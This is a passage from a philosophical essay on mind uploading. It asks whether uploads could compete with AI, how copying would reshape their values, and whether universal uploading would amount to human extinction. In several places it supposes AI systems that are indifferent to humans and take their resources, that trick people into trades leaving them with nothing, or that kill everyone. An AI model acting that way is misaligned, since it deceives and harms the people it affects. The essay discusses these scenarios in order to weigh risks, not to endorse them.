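De Garis wrongly expected computers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. His argument doesn't depend on that forecast, since the brain's share of the processing would be tiny even if the machine were only a thousand times as powerful as the brain. A more serious problem is that he measures importance by the amount of processing. A few hundred legislators can set the direction of a country of millions, and a small human part could similarly set the goals of a much larger machine.

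Keeping the human part in charge means the machine has to wait for a slow human mind to approve its decisions, so a rival machine that doesn't wait will be faster. If the machine stops waiting for approval, the human part is no longer in charge.

Chess provides some evidence on whether people could keep pace. After Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of a grandmaster and a chess program could still beat programs playing alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) says that this lasted about ten years and that the human now adds nothing. The essay suggests that there may be a similar period in which human-AI hybrids outperform AIs, but that it will probably be over before anyone can build the hybrids. It adds that some eccentric rich people might merge anyway, which would only make them "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else."

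Chess is a narrow test because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Much other work involves deciding what is worth doing, and people might contribute to that for longer. But they can tell a machine their preferences without merging with it, so this is a weak reason to expect hybrids to be more competitive.

### Extending a brain on its own plan

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that what happens to the human part depends on how someone extends the brain. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could change how the original brain works. But it seems possible in principle to build an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain and let the two integrate gradually. A person who did this might stay roughly human and keep their original values.

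An upload could have extra simulated cortex, made of the same kinds of model neurons as the rest of its brain and following the same learning rules. The new tissue would be blank at first. Over months or years, the upload would store memories and skills in it, much as people do in the brains they were born with. The upload's existing memories and attachments would shape what the new tissue learned, so the original mind would not have a separate machine mind to compete with.

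Evolution did something comparable when it produced a human brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, using largely the same kinds of cells. Adding more of the same can apparently make a big difference to what a brain can do. But humans don't want what chimpanzees want, so the comparison is not encouraging about whether an upload would keep its values. An upload might preserve its values better than evolution did, because it would be growing around a particular person's memories. Nobody has tested this, and Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that even smaller differences could lead people to adopt "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones.

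Adding simulated cortex that follows the brain's own plan is a promising way for uploads to improve while staying human, but even if it worked perfectly, there would be no reason to think they could keep pace with AI. Each new piece of cortex would take as much computing power to run as the old. An upload with twice the brain might be far more capable than before, but it would also need about twice the chips, and an AI with the same number of chips would probably do more with them.

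### How selection would change uploads

Another problem is that some uploads will make more copies of themselves than others, so the population of uploads will come to resemble those that copy themselves the most.

Natural selection among biological humans is slow because a generation takes decades and children only partly resemble their parents. A copy of an upload begins with all the original's skills and opinions, and making it takes only as long as copying the data and finding hardware to run it. Selection could therefore act quickly and directly on people's attitudes.

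In 1994 Robin Hanson described how this might happen through the job market, and Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize his argument. Employers will want to copy uploads who are good at their work, and at least some of those uploads will agree. Suppose nine of ten uploaded accountants refuse to be copied and one consents. A firm that needs a thousand accountants makes 990 copies of the one who consented. Now 99 percent of accountants are content to be copied, although none of the original ten has changed their mind.

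A firm that copies an uploaded accountant for its busy season will want to delete most of the copies afterward. Workers who object are inconvenient, so next time the firm copies someone who doesn't mind deletion as long as another copy remains. Copying also produces a trained adult at once, while raising a child takes about twenty years, so people who would rather have children than copies leave fewer minds like their own. Hanson expects most uploads to be comfortable with being copied, unconcerned about deletion if a copy survives, and not very interested in having children the old way.

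Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that none of this depends on employers, since a nation, a family or even one person could gain an advantage by self-copying. Carl Shulman, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, goes further and describes copies that would readily sacrifice themselves for the rest.

A small advantage builds up over repeated copying. Suppose 1 percent of uploads have modified themselves in some useful way and multiply faster as a result, so that the ratio of modified to unmodified uploads rises by 10 percent with each round of copying. After *n* rounds, the ratio is (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ. The two groups are equal in size when 1.1ⁿ reaches 99, which takes about 48 rounds.

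| Rounds of copying | Modified uploads as a share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

If a round takes a year, people have almost half a century before the groups are equal, but only eleven months if it takes a week. Either way, the modified uploads are still a small minority halfway to that point, so anyone who warned about them then might struggle to convince others.

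If hardware is growing quickly, the number of unmodified uploads could rise even as their share of the population falls to 1 percent. But if there is only room for a million uploads, their number falls from 990,000 to about 10,000. The calculation also assumes that nobody moves between the two groups. If unmodified uploads see their modified neighbors prospering and decide to modify themselves too, the unmodified share falls faster.

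It is harder to say what the useful modification might be. Nick Bostrom, again according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, suggests that people could outsource their skills to external modules that have no consciousness. An upload might begin with modules for arithmetic and translation, each of which works better than the part of the mind it replaces, and later add modules for planning and for judging other people. Each module makes the upload more productive, but it may end up doing excellent work while experiencing nothing. The modules might also alter their users' values, and if they give those users a large enough advantage, uploads who refuse them will lose out.

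This argument assumes that the best modules would be unconscious, but nobody knows whether they would be. Bostrom has another version that doesn't depend on that assumption. Much of what makes life worthwhile, including humor, love, literature and bringing up children, depends on abilities that were useful to our ancestors. If those abilities stop being useful to uploads, they might gradually disappear, even from minds that remain fully conscious.

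Sotala and Harri Valpola consider minds that join together. The two halves of an ordinary brain communicate through a thick bundle of nerve fibers, and artificial connections could link several uploaded brains in a similar way. An engineer and a doctor designing a medical device now have to explain everything to each other in words. If they joined their minds, each might know what the other knew. Those willing to join could gain a lot, and sharing memories would further blur the boundaries between them. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that most humans might eventually no longer be distinct people "in any real sense of the word".

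Under Hanson's mechanism, individuals survive but care less about surviving. Under Bostrom's, people may lose the capacity to enjoy life. Joining minds could preserve enjoyment but remove the individual who had it. Someone who thinks of death mainly as the end of experience might accept joining and be horrified by Bostrom's modules.

All of this is speculation about a population that doesn't exist, and none of the three mechanisms is certain to operate. Selection requires that uploads differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies each upload makes. The original people would certainly differ, and copying would preserve their differences almost perfectly. The third condition is much less certain, because love or a fear of deletion might not hold an upload back. A worker who is afraid of deletion might be more careful, and people who love each other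 often work well together. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the dynamics might be less bad than they seem, and add that values have often differed between generations.

### Does being like the AIs protect anyone?

An upload that failed to keep pace might still be safe if AIs treated it as one of their own. Altman's 2017 argument for the merge relied on a similar idea, that once people and AIs were indistinguishable, AIs would have no separate group to turn against.

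Moravec describes a world in which becoming more like AIs wouldn't protect uploaded people. Both live on a vast computer network, where they trade their work for memory and computing time. Those that produce too little to trade for what they use "eventually shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures." This happens to AIs as well as to former humans, and it doesn't require any hostility toward humans.

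Uploading could even make the competition worse by making people more like AIs. Biological people and AIs already compete for some things, such as land and energy, but biological people can live without data centers. An upload would depend on them and need the same resources as the AIs, and every chip it ran on would be one that an AI could use for something else.

Uploading would also expose people to attacks that can't reach them now. An attacker who took over the hardware running an upload could immediately replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an attacker with enough of the victim's personal information might impersonate the victim so that no one noticed the murder. One flaw in widely used software could kill an enormous number of people quickly. The minds best at stealing hardware would also make the most copies of themselves,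 which is another way selection could change the population for the worse.

Being hard to tell apart from AIs might protect uploads from an AI that hated humans in particular. But the usual worry is about an AI that is indifferent to humans and wants their resources, and such an AI has no need to find out whether the mind using a chip was once human.

The disguise might also fool biological people. In the conflict that de Garis predicts, those who oppose building godlike machines see people who are turning themselves into machines as part of the same enemy, and plan to kill both before it is too late. Some of the people who want to become machines hope that the dispute will vanish once everyone has done so, but their growing presence only alarms the other side. De Garis expects billions of deaths, partly because he extends a graph of deaths in past wars into the late 21st century. That is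 a poor way to forecast a war, but his scenario does identify a real difficulty, because biological people who fear AI will also fear uploads if nobody can tell the two apart.

The most plausible protection would come from law. Hanson thinks the best way to control AGI risk is a legal framework that both AGIs and humans have an interest in upholding. An AI that others could overwrite has reason to want a law against overwriting minds, and a law written for digital minds in general would cover uploads. In this respect an upload might be better placed than a biological human, whose needs the AIs don't share.

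But an AI strong enough to defend itself would have less use for such a law. Lawful trade can be dangerous too. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that much smarter AGIs could trick people into a series of trades that respected their property rights but left them with almost nothing. An upload that thinks like a human could fall for the same trades. To be safe from them, it would have to be roughly as capable as the AIs, and being digital wouldn't by itself make it that capable.

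### Compete or stay human

Uploads who stay human will therefore probably lose to AIs that get more out of the same hardware, but if they change themselves enough to compete, they may keep very little of what they hoped to save.

Moravec accepts this almost cheerfully. He compares an ordinary human mind in his computer network to someone plodding in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Such a mind needs a simulated body and someone to translate everything it deals with into familiar objects, so that data might appear as books and accounts as piles of gold. A few humans may find a niche making "human-flavored art", but many will feel pressure to economize.

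Uploaded people begin by removing the simulated body, along with the parts of the mind that interpret its senses. Simpler programs supply roughly the same experience, with only the details the person would have noticed. This saves a good deal of computation, but the AIs still think in ways that suit their work better. People then start to replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs, and gradually become much like them. Moravec thinks the resulting mind might be wonderful in its clarity and understanding, but "could in no sense be considered any longer human."

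Each step in this story is a voluntary and sensible response to the last, which makes the process hard to stop from within. A person might decide in advance never to replace their sense of humor, but they would have to keep refusing while competitors who had replaced theirs bought up the hardware. At the workshop Wiley describes, Tallinn raised a related worry that there might be highly capable emulations that weren't quite human, and that an emulation might gain some other advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

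The dilemma has questionable premises. It assumes that human ways of thinking are inefficient, which is likely but unproven, and that an upload must compete to survive. It also treats "human" as something a mind either is or isn't, but people will disagree about how much change is too much and whether the changed minds would still count as humanity. Someone who cares mainly about preserving a few traits, such as affection and curiosity, could accept losing much else, but would still need a way to protect those traits from competition.

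### Limits on competition

One way to protect uploaded people is to restrict competition. A government could license copying, ban modules that alter their users' values, or guarantee every upload enough computing time to live on. Moravec favored government intervention on behalf of biological humans. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought that robots would otherwise squeeze people out of existence, but that taxes could support human populations for a long time.

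Limits that only reduce the advantage of modified uploads would delay the outcome without preventing it. In the earlier example, if their advantage were cut from 10 percent to 1 percent, they would equal the unmodified in number after about 462 rounds of copying instead of 48. To keep the makeup of the population from changing, a government would have to remove the advantage entirely or keep reserving room for the unmodified regardless of how much they produced.

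The limits would also have to apply to AIs. Limits on uploads alone would protect human values from other uploads, but AIs could still outcompete everyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that any scheme for living alongside AGIs needs strong enforcement, and that humans could not provide it alone for long, so the enforcers would have to include AGIs with the right values. But people who had such AGIs could also ask them to protect biological humans. Uploading might still appeal to people for other reasons, such as a longer life, but they wouldn't need it to avoid displacement.

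The same difficulty affects uploads that retire. An upload with savings would not need to earn a living, and it could make the savings last by running slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, it would use roughly a hundredth of the processing, though it would still have to pay for storage. Moravec notes that a thousand years in passive storage might feel like no time. Biological retirees can't slow or pause themselves like this, so uploads might be able to live on a much smaller share of the world's wealth. But they would be almost helpless, because a mind that wakes up once a century depends completely on others to respect its property and leave its hardware switched on.

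### Buying time

Sotala and Yampolskiy propose a more modest use for uploads. They expect that AGIs will eventually be able to outperform uploads in every field, so they conclude that uploading alone would be only a short-term solution. But it might give people time to find a better one. Uploads created before AGI would already have some of a digital mind's advantages when AGIs appeared, and would find it easier than biological people to control those AGIs, at least for a while.

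A research team could upload itself and run much faster than everyone else. At a hundred times normal speed, it would have a century to work on making AI safe while one year passed outside. With no rival close behind, it would also be under less pressure to take risks to save time. This avoids much of the dilemma, because the team has to stay ahead only until it finishes the work. It can forbid copying or modifying its members, and selection may not change a small group with such rules very much. The members could still change in other ways, and nobody knows how a century in such a small group would affect a person.

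The plan requires emulation to arrive before AGI, which current forecasts suggest is unlikely. Running ten people a hundred times faster would take 20 million H100s, if the number of chips rises in step with speed. That is half of what *AI 2027* expects the world to have at the end of 2026, and connecting so many chips might not produce the full increase in speed. The team would also hold tremendous power over everyone else, so Sotala and Yampolskiy say its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

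They add that such a team would be useful even if the uploads weren't conscious, or weren't the same people as the originals. This makes buying time easier to defend than the rest of the proposal, since it doesn't depend on anyone surviving the transfer. But it also changes who benefits, because a team that succeeded would make AI safe for people who had stayed biological, and most of them would have no need to be uploaded.

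## If everyone uploaded, would humanity be extinct?

The fourth premise is that humanity and each person who uploads both survive the change. Either could survive without the other. For instance, every person might live on as an upload while the species they had belonged to died out.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had uploaded and no biological humans were left. Their report focuses on how AI could cause human extinction, partly because people can agree on extinction more easily than on other kinds of global catastrophe. They grant that emulations make even this concept disputable, but they leave the question open because they suspect that most current safety research would be much the same whatever the answer. That is reasonable for a researcher trying to stop an AI from making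 the Earth unlivable, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether the whole population should upload.

People can also agree that extinction would be terrible but mean different things by "extinction". In May 2023, Sam Altman signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, points out that some notable signatories didn't mean the end of our species. Altman has said he would love to be uploaded. If everyone followed him, the signatories might disagree about whether the extinction they warned of had happened.

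### Definitions of extinction

Torres separates three kinds of extinction. In *terminal* extinction, Homo sapiens disappears forever. In *final* extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In *normative* extinction, it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. (In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal" more narrowly, for a species that dies out without successors.)

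If everyone uploaded, terminal extinction would follow once the last biological human was gone, unless the uploads later grew new people from stored DNA. Final extinction would not occur, because the uploads would be successors. Normative extinction would depend on what the uploads were like. If they wrote poetry and went to bars as people do now but experienced nothing, many of the futurists Torres criticizes would consider that no better than leaving no successors at all.

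These futurists mostly use definitions of humanity that are much broader than the species. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and an existential risk as one that threatens to end such life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as a risk to humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that he doesn't mean to exclude the successors of Homo sapiens. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would count any new kind of moral agent that humans created as part of humanity.

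Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions of existential catastrophe. One is the extinction of the human species, which Greaves rejects for two reasons. The species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only dying out too early could be a catastrophe. And if our descendants evolved so far that biologists classed them as a new species, that alone would be no cause for concern.

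The comparison with evolution supports uploading less than it seems to. Evolution takes many thousands of years, no parent has a child of a noticeably different kind, and nobody has to die early. Uploading could replace the whole population within one lifetime, and it might kill everyone who undergoes it. Greaves's example shows that the end of a species needn't be bad, but the way it ends still could be.

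On these broad accounts, refusing to change could also be a disaster. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology may be an existential catastrophe, and Ord writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now may "squander our legacy". A world where everyone remained a holdout forever might therefore count as a failure even if its people were content.

The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, agrees that the survival of the species isn't enough for humanity to survive. She imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and a catastrophe that leaves only one man and one woman, who can barely feed themselves. Homo sapiens still exists in both cases, but she thinks humanity is over. Unlike Bostrom and Ord, she also thinks the species is necessary. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so humanity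 would end if uploads replaced people, even if the uploads could do everything people can.

The table applies these definitions to three imaginary futures. One definition comes from Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for Homo sapiens and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones (quoted in Torres, 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

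| Humanity is extinct if... | Everyone becomes a conscious upload | Everyone becomes an upload that experiences nothing | A conscious AI kills everyone and lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens is gone forever (terminal) | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Homo sapiens is gone and left no successors (final) | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| The successors lack consciousness (normative) | Not extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
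| No Earth-originating intelligent life remains (Bostrom) | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| No humans or descendants of comparable moral status remain (Greaves and MacAskill) | Not extinct | Probably extinct | Not extinct, if the AI is a descendant |
| No human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing remain (Finneron-Burns) | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |

As the last column shows, on most of the broad definitions an AI could murder eight billion people without causing human extinction, which should worry anyone who favors them. Torres compares this to genocide rather than omnicide, the killing of everyone. It would still be an atrocity, and Bostrom or Greaves could say so. But the fact that humanity wasn't extinct would be very little comfort, and it may not be much comfort about a world of uploads either.

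Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless unless the speaker explains what "human extinction" means. That is a little strong, since nearly everyone who says it at least opposes killing the people alive now. Universal uploading is one of the few cases where the answer depends on the definition, because it could end the species without anyone intending harm.

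### Organisms or minds?

One way to choose between the definitions is to ask what kind of thing people are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, published in *Philosophy of AI*, Sauchelli argues that writers on AI risk often discuss threats to "us" without saying what "we" are, and that different theories of our nature imply different threats.

Animalism is the view that each of us is a living human organism. A person with a failing memory is still the same animal, and so is a patient kept alive by machines after all mental life has ended. If animalism is true, a world of uploads would contain none of us, even if the uploads remembered our lives and kept our promises.

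According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or a self. Its supporters often appeal to brain transplants. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would wake up in the new body. If we are minds, we may still exist in a world of uploads.

On the psychological approach, humanity might survive as uploads, but the approach doesn't settle what a mind can be made of. On one version, the mental states that make us who we are can occur only in a biological nervous system, so uploads are no more "us" than they are on animalism. Another version can accept uploads because it relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does in a mind, whatever that mind is made of. Sauchelli doesn't choose between animalism and the psychological approach, but he is not yet convinced that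 the right kind of consciousness is possible in digital form. He raises this doubt about AI systems, but it applies equally to uploads.

Sauchelli describes a case that is a problem for animalism. The environment deteriorates so quickly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial parts, until only the brain or nervous system is biological. They go on living together and may later decide to return to biological bodies. An animalist would have to call this extinction, because the organisms have not survived the change. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

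They probably would, but the case supports artificial bodies more than it supports uploading, because the people in it keep their brains. Someone could easily believe that these people survive and still doubt that anyone survives losing the brain as well as the body.

The paper does show that some advocates of uploading are inconsistent. Transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, often believe that they could live on in a computer. If so, they can't also define existential risk as a threat to Homo sapiens and its biological descendants, because on their own view we could survive after both were gone.

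### Who would count as "us"?

Sauchelli raises a problem for any broader definition of humanity, which must include our descendants but exclude a dangerous AI.

His first attempt is a property he calls H. An individual has H if it belongs to Homo sapiens or is some other kind of biological organism properly related to us. The relation might be ancestry, and might also include inheriting our culture. He imagines that environmental damage leads our descendants to develop traits so different that biologists class them as a new species, though they still speak some of our languages, enjoy our art and improve on our technology. H includes these people and excludes any AI that runs on chips, because such an AI isn't a biological organism. This is a problem for convergence, since H excludes uploads for the same reason.

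Without the word "biological", the rest of the definition could be read to include uploads, but each way of reading it that does so also seems to include some AIs.

The most obvious test of whether something is one of us is whether its mind is like ours. An upload passes because it is conscious and has memories, plans and a character. But engineers might build an AI from scratch that had all of these. Sauchelli accepts that if functionalism is true, such AIs may count as some of us, "perhaps as our exceptionally gifted brethren".

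Continuity with an earlier person can't be a condition for belonging to humanity. It would admit an upload, which remembers being someone, and exclude that AI, which has no human past. But it would also exclude newborn babies, who don't remember being anyone and are certainly human. Continuity may still explain how a person survives from one day to the next.

Babies do have human parents, so the test might be descent. An upload descends from a particular brain. But today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so people who call them our descendants have a case too. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that even a superintelligent AI that had replaced all biological humans could be a "super-successor", because humans created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his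 brother and went on to have descendants, some good and some bad. A definition based on cultural descent would therefore include the AI that Sauchelli wants to exclude.

Hostility would not be a good reason to exclude AIs from humanity either. Murderers are still human, and so are dictators who kill millions. If a hostile AI with a mind enough like ours killed everyone else, it would be more accurate to say that some of us had killed the rest than that humanity had gone extinct.

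The broadest definitions of humanity therefore weaken the case for convergence. If a mind like ours is enough to carry humanity on, AIs built from scratch could do so without anyone uploading. People might still upload to save themselves, but humanity's survival wouldn't depend on it. If humanity has to be biological, however, uploading everyone would end it. The proposal needs a definition that includes uploads but excludes equally humanlike AIs.

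The best reason to count uploads, but not AIs, as humanity is that uploads are particular people who are still alive. A world where your neighbors live on as uploads differs from one where AIs much like your neighbors have replaced them, even if an outsider couldn't tell the two apart. But this reason holds only if a person can survive uploading. If nobody does, the uploads are new minds modeled on the dead, and the case for counting them as humanity is not much stronger than the case for counting AIs.

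Advocates could also argue that an upload would be a safer successor than an AI, even if the original person died. Nobody knows how to check whether an AI is conscious, or whether its affection is anything like ours, but an upload at least copies a brain that had these features. This is a reasonable argument for the first uploads, but selection and self-editing would weaken it over time.

### Willing extinction

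Critch and Krueger distinguish two ways AI could lead to human extinction. An "unsurvivable" AI creates conditions in which the human species can't live. But people could also die out in livable surroundings, always able to prevent their extinction but never doing so. Critch and Krueger call this second kind "somehow willful" and say it may be very important, but they focus on the first. They advise readers who care about the difference to read "human extinction" as short for "involuntary human extinction" in some places.

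Universal uploading could be the clearest example of willing extinction. Nobody poisons the air or hunts anyone down. Everyone makes an appointment.

"Willful" may still be the wrong word, because it could cover a species that drifted into extinction as well as one that voted for it. Critch and Krueger call a technology unstoppable when people couldn't stop its effects even if they all suddenly agreed to. If the same test applies to preventing extinction, humanity counts as able to prevent it whenever unanimous agreement would be enough, even when there is no practical way to reach that agreement.

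The biological population could drift into extinction even if some people never uploaded. Torres notes that a population becomes too small to last when it lacks enough genetic diversity, and estimates of the minimum size range from 150 to 40,000 people. Suppose half of each generation uploads before having children, and the other half has just enough children to replace itself. The biological population then halves every generation. Starting from eight billion, it falls to 40,000 after about 18 generations, or roughly 530 years if a generation lasts 30 years. If nine-tenths of each generation uploads, this takes about 160 years.

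Nobody in this example has to want the species to end. Many uploads might be glad that other people were staying biological. Any generation could stop the decline by having bigger families, but one couple's decision would make no noticeable difference. By the time the danger was obvious, the holdouts might be too few or too scattered to reverse the decline, and their extinction would be involuntary.

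People may also upload because they expect others to. Suppose staying biological is worth 10 to each person if everyone else stays and 2 if nobody else does, rising steadily in between, while uploading is always worth 7. If a share *p* of the population stays, staying is worth 2 + 8*p*, which is more than 7 only when *p* is above 62.5 percent. If everyone expects at least two-thirds of the population to stay, everyone stays and gets 10. If everyone expects only half to stay, everyone uploads and gets 7. In the second case, each person makes the best choice given what they expect, but all of them end up worse off than if everyone had stayed.

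The numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different result. If uploading were worth 12, everyone would upload gladly, and the end of the species would be a side effect that few people regretted. So free individual choices can add up to an outcome nobody would have chosen, but they don't have to. To find out which had happened, someone would have to ask each person whether they would still have wanted to upload if most other people had stayed, not just whether they had agreed to it.

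### Would it be bad?

Torres separates two things that might be bad about extinction. *Going Extinct* is the process of dying out, and *Being Extinct* is the state that follows. According to *equivalence views*, only the process matters, so extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. According to *further-loss views*, the loss of everything that would have existed afterward is also bad. *Pro-extinctionists* mostly agree that a violent end would be terrible, but think Being Extinct would be better than going on.

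Philosophers usually discuss voluntary extinction by imagining that everyone stops having children. Jan Narveson, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in this if people choose it freely. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian who wanted as much happiness as possible, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome extinction through childlessness but not through killing.

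Uploading changes the example because somebody would remain. Sidgwick's objection disappears if the uploads are happy and numerous enough. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, estimate that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, so on their view biological humans were always going to be a tiny part of the total. Uploads might also continue the sciences and the arts, and they could remember the dead. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would be left to remember them.

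People with further-loss views are normally the most alarmed by extinction, but they would object least to everyone uploading, provided the uploads were conscious and stayed that way. If the uploads experienced nothing, they would consider it about the worst thing that could happen. On an equivalence view, it matters much more how the biological population ended. Nothing bad has happened if the last biological humans uploaded freely and survived, or died of old age. But if scanning killed them, or someone forced them into it, the uploads' happiness doesn't make up for that.

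Torres holds a qualified equivalence view, which fits awkwardly with Torres's strong opposition to any posthuman species replacing ours. If everyone uploaded freely and without harm, it is hard to see what someone with an equivalence view could object to. Torres can plausibly reply that the change would never happen that way. But that is an objection to coercion and killing, not to the loss of Homo sapiens itself.

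### Continuation, replacement and the species itself

Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans collectively have intrinsic value, and that if climate change or incurable viruses were about to wipe us out, we should try to pass some of that value on to artificial heirs. They have in mind humanoid robots that learn to imitate our most important characteristics, and they want them to be at least conscious or rational. An upload would presumably be a much more faithful heir, since it would reproduce a whole person instead of selected traits.

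But they propose this as a rescue from a threat that develops slowly enough to leave time to prepare. The argument supports uploading everyone only if biological humans are doomed anyway, which is the first premise of the case for convergence. If they aren't doomed, uploading everyone would cause the loss that the heirs were supposed to limit.

Others see the successor as a replacement and are happy with that. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He concludes that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* places some influential people in technology in this camp. Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural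 and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and accused someone who disagreed of "speciesism". The AI researcher Richard Sutton thinks succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it.

Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something, since every person's death is inevitable too. Shiller's argument is better, but it assumes that the living ought to give up their future so that beings who don't exist yet can have lives. On an equivalence view, a being that nobody ever creates hasn't lost anything. Advocates of uploading should also be careful about accepting his argument, because it applies to uploads as well. If an AI could have a better life than an upload on a fraction of the hardware, the argument implies that the uploads ought to make way too.

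People who value the biological species for itself have trouble explaining why. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that several theorists believe humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people, but they don't always mean the biological species. Johann Frick, for example, finds humanity special for its language, moral sense, art and sense of history, all of which a successor might also have.

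Finneron-Burns, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, suggests that it can matter *to us* that humans write the music, even if it makes no difference to the universe, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli objects that we would need a good reason why kinship should matter before we let it guide our policies.

People may not owe anyone a theory of why the human species matters to them. Parents who save their own child first don't usually owe one either. People value particular things as well as their qualities. If someone offered to replace the Great Sphinx with a longer-lasting copy, Egyptians could refuse without proving that the original was better. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, thinks valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. These points answer the charge that caring about the species is mere prejudice, though they don't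 oblige anyone who feels no such attachment to stay biological.

Handfield's *A good exit* argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If he is right, those reasons will be strongest for the people who refuse to upload. Even by the highest estimate Torres gives, 40,000 people could be enough to keep Homo sapiens going. But they would need breathable air, liquid water and a steady supply of food from an uploaded society that no longer used any of these.

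## Would a person survive being uploaded?

A person could fail to survive uploading in two ways. The upload might behave like them but experience nothing, or it might be conscious but be someone else with their memories. Proving that uploads are conscious would rule out only the first possibility. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of yours would be conscious, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin.

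### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers also gives the best-known argument that an upload would be conscious. He assumes that engineers could build a substitute for each neuron that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. This assumption may be false, since neurons might do something no computer can calculate. But if it is true, a surgeon could replace a whole brain one neuron at a time, as in Moravec's story, and the patient would behave just as they would have without the surgery. They would still say they were conscious after the last neuron was gone.

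Now suppose the finished upload experiences nothing. The patient's consciousness must have disappeared along the way, either all at once or gradually.

If consciousness disappeared all at once, then replacing a single neuron took someone from a full inner life to none. Chalmers asks what would happen if the surgeon replaced that neuron in ten smaller steps. Consciousness would either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them, and the surgeon could divide that step too. If consciousness never fades, however small the steps, then it depends on some minute part of a neuron, which is very hard to believe.

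If consciousness disappeared gradually, at some point the patient had only some of their experience left. Perhaps they saw everything in shades of gray. But their brain still produced the same behavior, so they went on picking out the ripe tomatoes and remarking on how red they were. They seem to have believed that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so badly wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness most probably remains throughout the procedure, and he thinks an extension of the argument shows that the kind of experience stays the same too.

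If he is right, the conclusion also covers destructive scanning, because the organization of the brain's parts keeps the patient conscious, and a good enough scan would reproduce it.

### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

The argument relies heavily on what the patient says and believes. But the substitutes reproduce behavior, including speech, so the patient will call the tomatoes red whatever they look like. Someone who doubts that chips can support experience has no reason to trust the patient's reports of experience once half the brain is chips.

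Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares the procedure to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to find out what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. A patient with perfect implants would have no such failures, and so might have no warning that their mind was shrinking.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers concedes that fading of this kind is strange but not logically impossible. It would be astonishing in an ordinary person, but less so in someone whose brain had parts built to produce the right words regardless of what the person experienced.

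Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, questions the argument in another way. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does, and that the brain activity behind it is holistic in a particular way. One way to picture this is that the patient keeps their full experience for a long time as their neurons are replaced, rather than losing colors first and sounds later. They then pass through a stage where there is no definite answer to whether they are conscious, and end up with no experience at all. No single neuron makes the difference, and the patient is never clearly conscious while badly mistaken about their experience. Mogensen concludes that people should be less confident that something made very differently from us could be conscious, but he doesn't claim to have shown that uploads would be unconscious.

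The argument that we probably live in a simulation cannot be used to prove that uploads are conscious. Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that Chalmers's case for a future singularity would, if it worked, show that a singularity had already happened. According to Chalmers, Prinz draws on Bostrom's argument that simulated beings would greatly outnumber others, so we are probably simulated ourselves. If we are, computers can support consciousness, because one supports ours. But we could be simulated only if simulated beings have experiences, which is the point in dispute.

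### Does consciousness require life?

Nobody knows how silicon could be conscious. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons could be conscious either, and he sees no difference in principle between the two. Others think there is an obvious difference, because neurons belong to a living thing.

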